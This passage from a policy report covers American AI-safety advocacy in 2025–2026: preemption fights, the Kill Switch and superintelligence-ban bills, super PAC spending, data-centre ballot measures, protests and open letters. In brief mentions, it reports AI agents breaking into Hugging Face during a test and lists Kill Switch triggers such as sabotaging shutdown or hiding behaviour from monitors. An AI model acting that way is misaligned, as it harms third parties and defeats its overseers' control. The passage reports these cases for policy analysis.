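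It is unclear whether volunteers can match ControlAI's results. Its advisers have refined their pitch over dozens of meetings, while most volunteers will have only a few. lgonza plans to study how volunteers and other organisations fare with the same approach, which should help show how much the results depend on the method and how much on the skill of the people who developed it.

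## Mass contact and election money in fights over American AI bills

American groups that want AI rules have tried to reach all of Congress at once, with petitions, calls and form emails. Since 2025 they have faced an industry that spends heavily on elections. Their clearest victory came early, in a fight over whether states could regulate AI at all.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, Republicans on a House committee added a clause to President Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. This is called preemption, when a federal law or rule stops states from making or enforcing their own. Congress had no national AI safety law to replace the state ones.

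The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. But under its Byrd Rule, senators can object to anything in the bill that doesn't affect taxes or spending. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore rewrote the clause so that states enforcing AI laws would risk losing federal broadband money.

The main events happened in this order:

- 16 May: 40 state attorneys general from both parties ask Congress to drop the clause.
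- 22 May: the House passes the bill by 215 votes to 214.
- 3 June: Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, says she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no.
- 17 June: a coalition of non-profits announces that over 60,000 people have signed its petition against the moratorium.
- 27 June: 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, ask Congress to remove it.
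- 29 June: Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican critic of the moratorium, agrees with Cruz on a five-year version that exempts some laws protecting children and artists.
- 30 June: Blackburn abandons the deal.
- 1 July: the Senate votes 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina votes to keep it.

Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025) names Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Americans for Responsible Innovation among the petition's organisers. The organisers mostly talked about sexual deepfakes, chatbots that are unsafe for children, and privacy. They also cited a poll in which more than four in five voters agreed that America "shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". That wording is hard to disagree with, and Common Sense Media helped run the poll.

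Sixty thousand signatures average 1,200 per state. Signing takes less effort than calling, and congressional staff give little weight to messages that take little effort. Some AI safety supporters also circulated scripts for daily calls to senators.

The 99–1 vote overstates how many senators the moratorium's opponents had persuaded. They needed 51 votes to remove it. Republicans held 53 seats, so four of them had to join the 47 Democrats and independents. Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had all objected in public, and once Blackburn's deal collapsed the moratorium was probably going to lose. Senators who had supported it, including Cruz, then voted to remove it.

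Constituents are only one possible influence on the handful of Republicans who shifted. The governors and attorneys general could speak directly to senators from their own party. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a large conservative audience, campaigned against the moratorium on his show. Blackburn also had her own reasons. Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and she announced a run for governor five weeks after the vote.

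The public record isn't enough to separate these causes, but Senate offices' dated logs of calls and emails would help. If contact mattered, senators whose constituents called in large numbers should have turned against the moratorium after the calls began, and more often than similar senators who heard little. Blackburn's log for 29 and 30 June would be the most interesting, since she changed her position within about a day. However, Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so offices would have to volunteer their logs. A campaign could also randomise which states it mobilises first, as in the experiments on constituent contact.

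Greene's admission suggests that contacting legislators could matter by alerting them to what a bill contains, even if it doesn't change their views on AI. She had voted for a very long bill without knowing about one of its clauses, and the bill passed by a single vote. A few calls about the clause before 22 May might have told her it was there.

### Preemption after the Senate vote

Republican lawmakers were circulating preemption language again by November 2025, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. House leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill, but the final bill did not include it.

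Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It required the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, much as Cruz's clause would have done. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override state AI laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

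The administration's pressure may have worked in Colorado. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's AI law, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because Governor Jared Polis had been uneasy about the original law since he signed it in 2024.

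In Utah, the White House opposed a bill by Doug Fiefia, a fellow Republican, that would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A state House committee approved it without dissent, but on 12 February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it did not advance. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

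Congress returned to preemption in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state AI rules for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the proposal.

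More than 130 groups also signed a letter to congressional leaders organised by Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group. Signatories included the service workers' union SEIU, Common Cause and the Center for Biological Diversity. The groups argued that states were the only enforcers protecting the public from AI, and that the freeze would come "at the very moment the technology is moving fastest", according to Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*.

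The proposal has since narrowed. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would bar "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a version that would let states go further than the federal rules. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The text of the new version is not yet public.

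Suppose the federal law gave companies 15 days to report an accident, while one state gave them 3 days and another gave them 30. A federal ceiling would override the 3-day rule. Trahan's outline would make the federal rule a floor, so the 3-day rule would stay in force and the 15-day limit would replace the 30-day one.

The letters may have contributed to this shift, but the midterm elections are at least as plausible an explanation. Trahan published her outline 16 days after Democrats won the House. In July she needed Republican votes to pass anything, and from January she will need far fewer.

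### The case for one national rule

Companies complain that state laws can conflict. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), cited laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. States may also define AI differently. Schruers argued that small businesses suffer most and may pull out of some states altogether (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

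CCIA's chief economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so nearly all of the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. His count of state legislation is more concrete, with 1,134 AI bills considered and 131 enacted in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

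Obernolte makes a different argument for the FRONTIER Act, saying it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This is a better argument for people worried about loss of control, because an AI system that escaped in California would not stay there, and a national law would also cover developers in states that have no law of their own. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

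The complaint about small businesses hardly applies to this bill, which covers only developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and few companies can afford that. The complaint is stronger against state laws on ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring software.

Opponents of preemption mostly doubt that Congress would replace the state protections that preemption removes. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said, and Congress has a poor record of passing technology laws. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. The 130 groups add that the few AI laws states have passed are similar by design.

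A floor would answer many of these objections but give companies less of what they want, since they would still face stricter rules in some states. Someone would also have to decide which rules count as stricter. If a state required faster accident reports than the federal law but fewer audits, a court could reasonably call the state's law either stricter or looser.

### The Kill Switch Act and the superintelligence ban

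Two other bills deal more directly with loss of control. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act two months later.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Number | H.R. 9917 | H.R. 10538 and S. 5493 |
| Systems covered | Those that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earn their operator at least $500 million a year | Superintelligence, plus a pause on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations |
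| Main requirement | Companies must be able to shut systems down and must obey emergency orders | Nobody may develop superintelligence, and the pause lasts until a new department has staff and safety rules |
| Heaviest penalty | $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | 20 years in prison |
| Committee | House Homeland Security | House Oversight; Senate Commerce |

Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that companies, rather than officials, would carry out shutdown orders under the Act. The Department of Homeland Security could start with milder steps, such as restricting users or cutting a system's computing power. It could act if a system sabotaged an attempt to shut it down, hid its behaviour from monitors or pursued a goal its developer never intended, or if unintended AI behaviour killed at least 10 people or did $100 million in damage.

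Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered that incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill excludes incidents during structed testing and covers only systems that companies offer to outsiders. The break-in began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Even if a lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they entered another company's systems, the model would still be unreleased. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, which is a long time in an emergency.

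The superintelligence bill would go much further. It would create a cabinet-level department to monitor advanced systems for dangerous capabilities, have those capabilities removed, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the law could face what Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* calls the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

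The Kill Switch Act has the better chance. It has a Republican co-author, and in January Lieu becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the House. He wants to pass the bill before this Congress ends. In the next Congress, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to reach the two-thirds of both houses required to override a veto from Trump.

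### Who asks people to write

ControlAI is behind much of the visible campaigning for the Kill Switch Act. It supplied the text for *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a page on 5 Calls, a website that gives callers a script and their representative's number. The page opens its case for the bill with the Hugging Face break-in, which the bill might not cover. The AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI also back the bill, according to Qazinform's *U.S. lawmakers propose AI 'kill switch' legislation*.

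The call script has a place for the caller's name and city but not for a personal reason for calling, though staff say a personal reason makes a message more useful. It tells people who reach voicemail to leave their full street address so that the office counts the call.

The ban has attracted help from outside the AI safety movement. The environmental group Food & Water Watch has a petition, *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, on the progressive website Daily Kos. It opens with the claim that top AI scientists see a greater than 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, rather than with concerns about water or electricity.

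ControlAI says its 195,000 messages urged officials to support legislation prohibiting superintelligence. It was already reporting that total in June 2026, before H.R. 9917 and H.R. 10538 existed, so the messages can't have asked anyone to co-sponsor either bill and don't measure support for them.

The total also amounts to few messages per office. If senders had spread them evenly over a year and across all 535 members of Congress, each office would have received about seven a week. In 2013, a typical office received at least 1,000 contacts a week. Seven could still stand out if few other constituents mention AI.

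### The case against a ban

The Standard reports that opponents of the ban make the usual argument about American competitiveness. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that others dismiss talk of extinction as hype for the AI industry.

The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill is open to more practical objections. It would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about twice 10²⁵, and a pause that covers a model that old reaches well beyond the systems that frighten people. Companies also could not modify or fine-tune covered systems during the pause, which could stop them from fixing a dangerous flaw unless the bill makes an exception.

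The pause would also last until the new department was fully staffed and had written its rules. Government departments can take years to set up, and an administration that wanted to stop AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. Supporters may see this as a reason for officials to hurry. The Kill Switch Act avoids this problem by letting development continue, but, like the British kill switch amendment, it would be least useful against a superintelligence.

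### What donors get

In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether political donors get better access to Congress. They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, which tried to arrange meetings between 191 congressional offices and its members in those districts. All the members who would attend were political donors. The group told a random selection of offices that the visitors were donors and told the rest only that they were constituents.

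When offices knew about the donations, senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often. The member of Congress or the chief of staff took part in 12.5% of cases, compared with 2.4% when the office thought the visitors were ordinary constituents. Both percentages are low, so the comparison rests on few meetings.

The experiment measured access, not votes, and it involved individual donors rather than super PACs. The lobbyists in Camp and colleagues' experiments gained little from access. Still, the donor experiment suggests that an AI campaigner who asks for a meeting will often get a junior staffer, while an industry donor gets someone more senior.

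### The super PACs

Two networks did most of the AI industry's election spending in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of rules. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, including $25 million each from the AI investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. It is led by Brad Carson, who co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman.

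AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Among other technology donors, Musk alone spent more, giving $474 million to Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), but much of that probably had little to do with AI policy.

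| Race | AI super PAC spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First: about $15 million for Alex Bores; Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against him | Bores lost |
| Valerie Foushee's Democratic primary, North Carolina | Public First: over $1.6 million for Foushee | Foushee won |
| South Carolina, Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
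| Montana's 1st District | Leading the Future's Republican arm: $590,428 for Aaron Flint (R); Guardrails Alliance: over $1 million against him | Flint lost |

Guardrails Alliance, which appears in the Montana race, is a newer super PAC that favours regulation. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) gives the figures for Foushee, and *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* (Daily Caller News Foundation) gives those for Guardrails Alliance.

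The New York race was the most expensive of these and the closest to a contest over AI safety. Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the developers of the most advanced models. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million to defeat him. Public First backed him and spent nearly twice as much, but he lost to Micah Lasher, who also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

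Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told WIRED that the network also wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into staying away from AI safety. If so, its success depends on how many bills lawmakers decided not to sponsor, which election results can't show. A researcher could compare how often state legislators proposed AI bills before and after the attacks on Bores began.

The donors seem to have had doubts. Greg Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation in September 2026, and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

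### How much the money and the issue mattered

Super PACs can have high success rates by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. On election night, White tallied in *Election results* what AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had spent on the primaries for 88 seats. They got the result they wanted in 80 seats, but 28% of their money went to the losing side because they lost some of the expensive races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

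Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost in November, but most might have lost without the money too, because Democrats won almost everywhere. Zimmermann (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections*, attributes the Democratic wins to voters' rejection of Trump's agenda, the war with Iran and rising costs.

Research on campaigning also suggests that late spending does little. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman reviewed 40 field experiments and ran nine more. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. They found effects in rare cases, such as when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to find persuadable voters. A candidate's position on data centres might be one such case. Annie Andrews, the Democrat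 who beat Graham in South Carolina, called her "Data Center Darline".

### Data centres on the ballot

Voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centres on 3 November, and the industry lost nearly all of them. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that voters approved 44 restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio. According to Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026), Ballotpedia counted 47 measures decided in 2026, 46 of them in favour of tighter limits. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents.

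Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* describes a mixture of permanent bans, temporary pauses and limits on size or consumption, so Mother Jones overstates the result when it reports that voters everywhere else either banned data centres or halted all planned ones. At least six places voted for outright bans, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). One Kansas measure bars for ten years any facility that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

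These limits have little to do with superintelligence. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) names electricity costs, land use and local control as voters' concerns. Jamil Davis, who organises Black voters in northern Florida, told Mother Jones that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. In Memphis, Black-led groups had already spent years fighting pollution from xAI's facility.

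Local bans also do little to slow AI overall. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 300 bans have delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expects to bring 38 gigawatts into use by 2027. A developer can often build in the next county, which helps the residents who objected but doesn't change the risk of losing control of an AI system.

In the exit poll that AI campaigners like to quote, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. The question combined the two subjects, so the result doesn't show what voters were worried about. The 56% could include people angry about their electricity bills, people afraid that AI could cause human extinction, and people who voted for a candidate because he promised more data centres.

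Pollsters could separate these groups by asking about a data centre that paid for its own electricity, made no noise and stood a hundred miles away. People who mainly worry about bills and noise should mostly drop their objections, while those who worry about what the AI inside it might do should still object. Counting those who still object would give a much better estimate of how many votes a candidate could win by campaigning on AI risk.

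## Protests, open letters and warnings from AI company staff

Protesters can say exactly what worries them about AI, while exit polls can group fear of extinction with anger about electricity bills. Since 2023, protesters have marched, fasted and chained a door shut to try to stop the development of advanced AI. Scientists and AI company employees have signed open letters. In September 2026, one researcher's resignation prompted members of Congress to call for new rules within a day. The House left early that month for the election campaign without voting on an AI safety bill.

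### Marches

London's protests started very small and have grown. In May 2024, PauseAI held protests in 14 cities before an AI summit in Seoul, and about 20 people came to the one in London, according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that a few dozen people came to a London protest in summer 2025, and that a march in February 2026 had about 300 people at its peak. Pull The Plug, which organised that march with PauseAI, counted 500 across the whole day, including the discussion groups afterwards.

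Attendance at AI safety protests in San Francisco has not grown steadily. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes the Stop the AI Race march on 21 March 2026 as the largest AI safety protest in American history. The group behind it drew more than 200 people in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. Only dozens marched on 17 September, when AI safety was prominent in the news, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). They called for a pause, a global treaty and a local "AI state of emergency", and urged OpenAI and Anthropic employees to quit. The September protest was on a Thursday and the March protest was on a Saturday, which may explain part of the drop.

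In August 2026, climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders launched Irreplaceable, a group that tried to spread protest more widely. On 20 October it held a national walkout for a freeze on AI development, with rallies in 50 cities and college campuses. About two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). If the other rallies were about the same size, only about 1,200 people took part nationwide.

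Organisers hope a march will show officials how many people care, attract reporters and give new supporters something to join. Aleesa Carbo, a student and AI researcher at the July march, thought demonstrations might not be enough by themselves but could lead more people to contact their representatives.

### Hunger strikes and blockades

Individual activists have held hunger strikes outside AI companies' offices. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter of the activist group Stop AI began a fast of about a month outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. Michaël Trazzi, who now leads Stop the AI Race, fasted for about a week outside Google DeepMind's London office. He wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing more advanced models if the other major developers did the same. The demand was much milder than the tactic, since agreeing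 would have required little of DeepMind unless its rivals agreed too.

Stop AI has also used blockades. On 22 February 2025, its members padlocked a chain across the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could continue on the pavement a few feet away, but they refused to move, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026).

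A jury convicted one of them, a retired teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, on four misdemeanour counts. The judge dismissed one count on free speech grounds and sentenced her to 14 days in jail, requiring her to serve seven. IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ* reports that others have described this as the first jail sentence over an anti-AI protest. Kaufmyn said she had wanted to sound the alarm, and the trial gave her side a chance to do so when the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified about how hard it is to guarantee that future AI systems will be safe. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict showed that protesters can't endanger public safety to achieve their aims.

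Stop AI has struggled to gain support in San Francisco. About 20 people came to the press conference about Kaufmyn's sentence, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Kaufmyn said the group was shifting its focus from company executives to the city's legislators, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

Others have continued with direct action. In August 2026, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*. The occupation probably got much more coverage than 13 students protesting outside would have.

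### Open letters

An open letter's influence depends on who signs it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which goes further than the 2023 sentence on extinction. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. More than 100,000 people have signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, so a politician of either party can find a signatory whom their voters trust.

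"Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, made a weaker request. More than 1,000 AI company employees signed it. They included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. The signatories said that industry, government and society may need "the option" of buying time to deal with emerging risks, and that competition pressures companies not to slow down alone.

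People who sign this letter can still train bigger models. But they know far more than most people about what their companies are building, and they were asking for government help to restrain their own work. Some campaigners urged Americans to write to their members of Congress that same week, so that congressional offices would hear similar warnings from experts, constituents and the news at once.

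### Do protests change minds?

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that protesters gain influence by showing worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Wouters and Walgrave tested this in *Demonstrating Power* (2017) by showing 269 Belgian national and regional politicians television news reports of a demonstration, edited so that each of the four features varied at random. Numbers and unity changed the politicians' opinions most.

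That is discouraging for hunger strikers, who mostly display commitment. It is also a problem for march organisers, because the easiest way to get a bigger crowd is to invite people with other grievances. The February march in London brought together people worried about extinction, jobs, art and democracy. Maxime Fournes, who heads PauseAI's global organisation, told the crowd that they disagreed about much but had all concluded that AI should slow down. In October, protesters outside OpenAI carried signs that read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". A politician might see a large, united movement against AI, or several small ones with little in common. Putting the same demand on every banner would help the movement look united.

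Another experiment, on 1,003 Belgian local politicians, suggests that protest size matters less. *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests* describes how they reacted to imaginary protests that varied in size, peacefulness and how easily politicians could act on the demand. Peaceful protests produced the most responsive reactions, while large ones mostly affected only a party's agenda. Reactions also depended on whether politicians saw the protesters as their own voters. San Francisco's supervisors can't ban superintelligence, but Stop the AI Race could test the effect of achievable demands by asking them for something they can do, such as hold a hearing.

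Both experiments measured what politicians said, not how they voted. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), by Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, looked at elections and votes in Congress after the Tea Party, a conservative movement, held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. Places with big rallies later voted Republican more often, but conservative places would have done so anyway.

To get around this, the researchers compared places where it rained that day with similar places that stayed dry. Rain kept people away from some rallies, and whether it rained was close to random after accounting for how often each place gets rain. In the dry places, the local movement was stronger afterwards, Republicans won more votes in the 2010 midterms, and sitting members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each additional protester produced well over one extra Republican vote. This is evidence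 about the effect of rallies only if the rain affected the election solely by keeping people at home that day, which seems reasonable.

The Tea Party result supports Carbo's hope that protesters go on to do other things, but it's hard to apply to AI. Several hundred thousand people attended the Tea Party rallies, and they had an obvious way to act on their views by voting Republican. The October walkout took place at many sites on one day, as a study of the same kind requires. But if rain reduced a crowd from 24 to 12, no researcher could detect the effect in an election result.

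### Radical flanks and violence

Activists sometimes defend disruptive protest by saying that it makes moderate groups look reasonable. Researchers call this a positive radical flank effect, as opposed to a negative one, in which extremists discredit the whole movement. One PauseAI leader told Wired that the group's tactics were "actually very moderate" and that he wanted the group to be "the moderate base" for other organisations, according to ReadWrite.

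Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested the idea in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), using two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about a moderate animal rights or climate group alongside another group that was either moderate or radical. They supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics such as property destruction. Radical demands didn't have this effect. So Stop AI's padlock might increase support for PauseAI, but its call for a permanent ban probably wouldn't make a temporary pause look moderate.

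A study of a real campaign found a similar result. In November 2022, activists from Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after, and reported the results in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The study had no control group, so something else in the news could have contributed.

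Extreme tactics, such as blocking traffic or vandalism, usually reduce support for the movement that uses them. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found this effect across several experiments in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020). People identified less with the protesters, even when they already sympathised with the cause.

Violence can do much more damage, according to Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020), a study of Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests shifted about 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points towards the Democrats in presidential elections. For 1968, Wasow used rainfall much as Madestam and colleagues did, and estimated that violent protests moved white voters 1.5 to 7.9 points towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide the election. Newspaper coverage of nonviolent protests focused on civil rights, especially when police or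 mobs attacked the marchers, while coverage of violent protests focused on crime. AI protesters can't expect the same sympathy from peaceful protest alone, since the police in San Francisco responded to the blockade only by cutting a chain and issuing citations.

There has been at least one serious attack on an AI executive. On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged a 20-year-old Texan with attempted murder and attempted arson, and that he pleaded not guilty. Officers found a document that called for killing the heads of AI companies. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that the suspect had also written online about AI causing human extinction. These writings suggest a motive,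 though a July court hearing also brought out new details about his mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026).

PauseAI condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been one of its activists. He had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, and a moderator warned him about one of them. PauseAI argued that people with legitimate fears are more likely to act alone if they lack peaceful ways to be heard. The Zambian Observer's *A flaming Molotov cocktail hits OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home* reports that Stop AI also condemned the violence. The Indian Express' *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman’s house* reports that Altman called for less heated rhetoric but described fears about AI as "justified" and said he welcomed good-faith criticism.

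The Molotov attack also exposes a weakness in the flank experiments, whose participants read about two clearly separate groups. Moderates can benefit from a contrast with extremists only if the public can tell them apart. Early reports described the suspect as a likely follower of PauseAI, so readers had little reason to see PauseAI as the reasonable alternative.

None of these studies was about AI. A group planning a large march could cheaply provide some of the missing evidence by surveying the same people before and after it, as Ostarek and colleagues did. The group should ask about support for PauseAI, for groups that want milder rules and for specific laws, because a protest might raise support for one and lower it for another.

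### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote on X that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026) reports that the thread had nearly 76 million views within hours. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so the number of people who read the thread may be far lower.

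As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he didn't claim it was fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone. He was at OpenAI from 2023 until July 2026, so he had seen Anthropic first-hand for a little over two months at most.

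Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. He responded that Coxon was "correct", put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10%, and said of Anthropic that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also said that current models pose relatively little risk. Common Dreams reported that a third researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction but keep developing it because of commercial incentives and fear of less responsible rivals.

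Politicians responded quickly:

- On 9 September Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for technology, told a television audience that he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning". Bernie Sanders promised a ban on superintelligence. Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI to ask about the attack on Hugging Face.
- In the same week, the Democratic senators Mark Kelly, Chris Murphy and Patty Murray called for new rules, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of the House on AI. The Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal sent his own letter to OpenAI.
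- On 15 September Sanders and Bannon spoke to nearly 300 people at a Future of Life Institute event in Washington. They agreed that AI needed curbs, but Sanders hoped for a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to remove Chinese nationals from American AI labs.
- On 16 September ten House members, three of them Republicans, asked congressional leaders to "urgently advance legislation" on AI.

Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, had already rejected an emergency session. He said that he supported safeguards, but that Congress knew less about AI than the companies did and that rushing to regulate would let China win, according to KPCW's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) and Common Dreams. Haste is a fair worry about an emergency session, since lawmakers could easily write bad rules for a technology that few of them understand, but it's a weaker reason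 not to act on bills they had been able to study since July. The House then went home early and wasn't due back until after the November elections, according to NPR's *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (2026).

### The messenger or the incidents?

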